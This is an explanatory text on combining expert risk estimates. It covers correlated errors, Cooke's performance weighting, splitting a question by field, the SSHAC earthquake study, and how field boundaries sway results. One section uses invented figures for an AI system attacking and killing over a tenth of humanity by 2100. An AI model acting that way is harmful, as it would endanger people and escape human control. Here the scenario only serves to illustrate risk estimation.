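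### From one vote each to one vote per field

Suppose a panel has one ecologist, who puts the risk at 10%, and nine members from another field, whose estimates average 1%. With one vote each, the ecologist has 10% of the weight and the pooled risk is 1.9%. If the panel instead gives each field equal weight, the ecologist has half the weight and the pooled risk is 5.5%.

Both rules are special cases of a more general one, which asks how far the engineers repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose each engineer's estimate equals the truth plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two engineers' errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* engineers then contains *n* variance terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms of *r*σ², all divided by *n*², so its variance is

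σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If *m* engineers made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine engineers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. The ecologist counts as one, so the ecologist's share is 1/2.8, or about 36%, and the pooled risk is about 4.2%. Adding engineers hardly changes the ecologist's share, which can't fall below a third because any number of engineers counts as at most 1/*r* = 2 independent ones.

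| Correlation of engineers' errors | Effective number of engineers | Ecologist's weight | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 17% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 22% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36% | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 45% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.5% |

On a panel of nine engineers and one member from another field, giving each member one vote is right if the engineers' errors are unrelated. If the engineers all make the same errors, each field should get one vote instead.

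One of the table's strong assumptions is that the ecologist's errors are independent of the engineers'. But all of these experts may have read the same faulty accident report. If the correlation between an engineer's error and the ecologist's is 0.2, the ecologist's best weight falls from 36% to 31%. If it is 0.5, the same as between two engineers, the weight goes back to 10%. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) state in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* that equal weights make sense only for experts who are equally informed and credible, and who are either independent or equally dependent on each other.

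The ecologist's errors must also be about as large as an engineer's. If they are typically twice as large, the ecologist's weight drops to 12% and the pooled risk to 2.1%. The ecologist's errors could easily be that large if the question is mostly about valves.

The table is also based on errors that add or subtract percentage points, which makes little sense for a risk of 1% that can't fall below zero. Estimates of small probabilities are more often wrong by some multiple. Applying the same weights to log odds gives a pooled risk of 2.3% instead of 4.2%, so the choice of scale matters about as much as the correlation does.

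The correlation is hard to estimate. Nine identical answers of 1% could mean that the engineers share a mistake or that they are all correct. Surveys offer a rough guide, because if fields differ only through shared errors, the correlation is roughly the share of the variance in answers that field explains. In the nanotechnology survey that share was 3.9%, which suggests a correlation of around 0.05. The ecologist would then get a weight of 13%, and the combined estimate of the risk would be 2.2%. Nordhaus's climate survey suggests a correlation of around 0.5, but that figure depends mostly on two people's answers.

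None of this applies if the ecologist's 10% comes from field data that the engineers have never seen. As Tammet and colleagues showed, the panel should then combine the evidence instead of averaging the estimates, and the answer can be 10%.

### Weighting people by test questions

In a 1991 book, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, set out a method for measuring how good each expert is. Experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question they give three values, which they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark out four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

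If *pᵢ* are those expected shares and *sᵢ* are the shares an expert actually gets over *N* questions, the mismatch is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which comes from comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is then

*w* = *C* × *K* if *C* is at least a cut-off α, and 0 otherwise,

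where *K* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined judgment the best score on the test questions.

In one example, an expert answers 20 questions and the true value falls outside the expert's ranges eight times, four on each side, when about two misses would be expected. The other 12 true values are split evenly above and below the expert's medians. Here *I* is 0.311, 2*NI* is 12.4 and *C* is 0.006. Narrower ranges cannot make up for this, because *K* varies much less than *C*, and a cut-off of 0.05 would reduce the weight to zero anyway.

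Suppose that on the ten-member panel the ecologist scores 0.6, four engineers score 0.3, the other five engineers fall below the cut-off, and everyone's ranges are equally narrow. The ecologist gets 0.6/1.8, or a third of the weight, and the pooled risk is 4%. If the ecologist falls below the cut-off, the pooled risk is 1%. Even a perfectly calibrated person has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05. Losing the only ecologist that way removes ecology from the result, whereas losing one engineer makes very little difference.

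The choice of test questions matters most for the only member from a field. If the engineers help the analyst write the questions, the questions will probably be about pumps and pressure vessels, and the ecologist's score will measure how well the ecologist knows that equipment.

Weighting experts by performance has a decent record. Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 on 33 studies done since 2006. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting won in 26 of the 33. Chance would produce that many wins about one time in a thousand. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had been less impressed in 2008, when performance weighting won in nine of 14 studies in a similar check, which could easily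 be luck.

All of this concerns quantities that someone can eventually measure. A panel on extinction has no comparable test questions, and in the 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk.

### Weighting each field on the part it knows

A panel can also split the question into parts and have each field estimate the part it has studied, rather than give each member a single weight.

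Suppose that AI specialists and security specialists both estimate the chance that an AI system will attack people and kill more than 10% of them by 2100. The numbers here are invented:

| Link | AI specialists | Security specialists |
|---|---|---|
| A system capable of such an attack exists | 80% | 10% |
| If it exists, it tries | 20% | 10% |
| If it tries, the attack succeeds despite the response | 2% | 50% |
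| All three | 0.32% | 0.5% |

Both groups think the risk is below 1%, and any ordinary pooling rule will also put it there. But each group's estimate is low because of a link that the other group knows better. Multiplying the AI specialists' figures for the first two links by the security specialists' figure for the last gives 80% × 20% × 50% = 8%.

The method can also lower an estimate. If the AI specialists instead say 50% for the last link and the security specialists say 2%, the groups' totals become 8% and 0.02%. These average about 4%, while the split gives 0.32%. The 2023 project on AI risk looked more like this case, since its sceptics relied heavily on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

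A lone security specialist among nine AI specialists would have all the weight on the last link and none on the others, so the number of AI specialists would no longer matter. The accident panel could divide its question in the same way. Each engineer might have reached 1% by multiplying a 5% chance of a leak by a 20% chance that a leak does serious harm, and the ecologist might have reached 10% by multiplying 12.5% by 80%. Combining the engineers' estimate for a leak with the ecologist's estimate for harm would then give 5% × 80% = 4%.

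However, the security specialist must have the same system in mind as the AI specialists. A security specialist who imagines today's chatbots might answer 2%, but might answer 50% after hearing what the AI specialists expect. That misunderstanding alone lowers the result from 8% to 0.32%. A chain also describes only one route to disaster, so the risks from other routes have to be added to its result.

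Some links in the argument don't belong to any field. For example, how governments would respond to a dangerous system is partly a geopolitical question, and superforecasters have the best record on those, though over much shorter periods. Whoever divides the question into parts also decides which field answers each part, and that choice can affect the result as much as any weight.

### The Livermore earthquake study

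In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plant sites in the eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare in that region, so both relied on experts. The two studies' median estimates were fairly similar, but their means differed a great deal at most sites.

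One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion, meaning how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake, chose a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. That expert's answers dominated the mean. For example, if four experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 2,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is almost 11 in 100,000. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 93% of that mean, even though it has only 20% of the weight.

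The US nuclear regulator (the NRC), the Department of Energy and the industry institute paid for a committee to recommend a better approach. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which advised on probabilistic seismic hazard analyses (PSHAs), deliberated for four years, according to *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009).

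The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were in procedure, not earth science. It advised panel members to act as evaluators who weigh every serious model, not as proponents of their own. Outside proponents can argue their case to the panel. Members then give their own view, followed by their estimate of how opinion is distributed among all informed experts. The panel aims to describe that distribution, so its members don't have to agree about the earthquakes.

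In their 1998 summary, Budnitz and colleagues discuss an outlier from an earlier study, an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view a fifth of the total. But if the whole panel, including the outlier, agrees that perhaps one in a hundred specialists would share it, Budnitz and colleagues think a weight of one in a hundred may be right.

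The same reasoning can raise a lone member's weight. Suppose 100 people study accidents of the kind our panel is considering, and 30 of them are ecologists. If the ecologist reports that half of those 30 would say 10% and everyone else would say 1%, the 10% view deserves a weight of 15%, more than the one seat in ten it holds on the panel.

The definition of an outlier in the guidance from Budnitz and colleagues fits a mixed panel badly. They define an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the others' and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts consider solid. Earthquake specialists can judge that about one another, but nine engineers may find an ecologist's field observations unconvincing because engineers rarely use them. The ecologist would then count as an outlier because of the difference in discipline.

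A National Academies review panel thought the committee's most important message was that results improve when experts are chosen carefully and their discussions are handled skilfully; neither of these is a formula.

### Who counts as a field

If each field gets equal weight, an organiser can manipulate the result by choosing how to divide the fields. Splitting the nine engineers into civil, mechanical and nuclear engineers makes four fields instead of two. The ecologist's weight then falls from a half to a quarter, and the pooled risk falls from 5.5% to 3.25%, though nobody has changed their opinion. Someone who wanted a higher figure could instead insist that engineering is a single field.

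Weights based on how often experts are wrong together are harder to manipulate, because putting the engineers under a different field name doesn't change their shared errors. But someone still has to estimate the correlations between experts' errors, and an organiser who can choose 0.2 or 0.8 has nearly as much freedom as one who can redraw the fields.

A more serious objection is that one person can't represent a field. The five ecologists in the earlier example answered 3, 4, 6, 10 and 17%. If the panel had included only one of them, and all nine engineers had said 1%, weighting the ten members equally would give a pooled risk between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the ecologist. Weighting the two fields equally would give between 2% and 9%. The more weight a panel gives to a field with only one member, the more its estimate depends on who that member is.

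Asking the ecologist to describe other ecologists' views helps a little, though people tend to think that others agree with them. Inviting a second ecologist helps more, because it gives the panel some idea of how far ecologists disagree. Having an ally may also help in discussion. In Stasser and Titus's study, seven groups chose candidate A when the facts were scattered among their members, and all seven started with at least two people who favoured him.

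Extra weight also magnifies mistakes. If the ecologist had said 60%, perhaps after misreading the question, the panel's answer would be 6.9% with one vote each, 22% with a correlation of 0.5 and 30.5% with equal weight per field. Averaging log odds with the 36% weight gives 5.7%. That is a reason to use log odds, but the same method would also reduce the influence of an ecologist who was right.

### Publishing the estimates separately

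The panel could leave the estimates unpooled, as Morgan would prefer, and report that nine engineers said 1% and one ecologist said 10%, with the reasons for each. Readers could then apply their own weights, and the panel would not have to justify a correlation of 0.5.

Reporting estimates by discipline leaves readers to combine them, probably less carefully. Some will take the figure that suits them, as Rossi feared regulators would. A row marked "ecologists" also presents one person's opinion as the discipline's, so it should give the number of people in it. If that number is one, the ecologist has lost the anonymity that the engineers still have, and may answer more cautiously next time.

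An official deciding whether to pay for a safety measure needs more than the two separate estimates. Suppose the measure is worth its price if the risk is above 3%. The pooled risk exceeds 3% when the ecologist's weight exceeds 22%, which happens when the correlation between the engineers' errors exceeds about 0.2. If the panel publishes that correlation threshold alongside the estimates, its members or the official only have to judge whether the correlation is higher than that, without agreeing on an exact weight.
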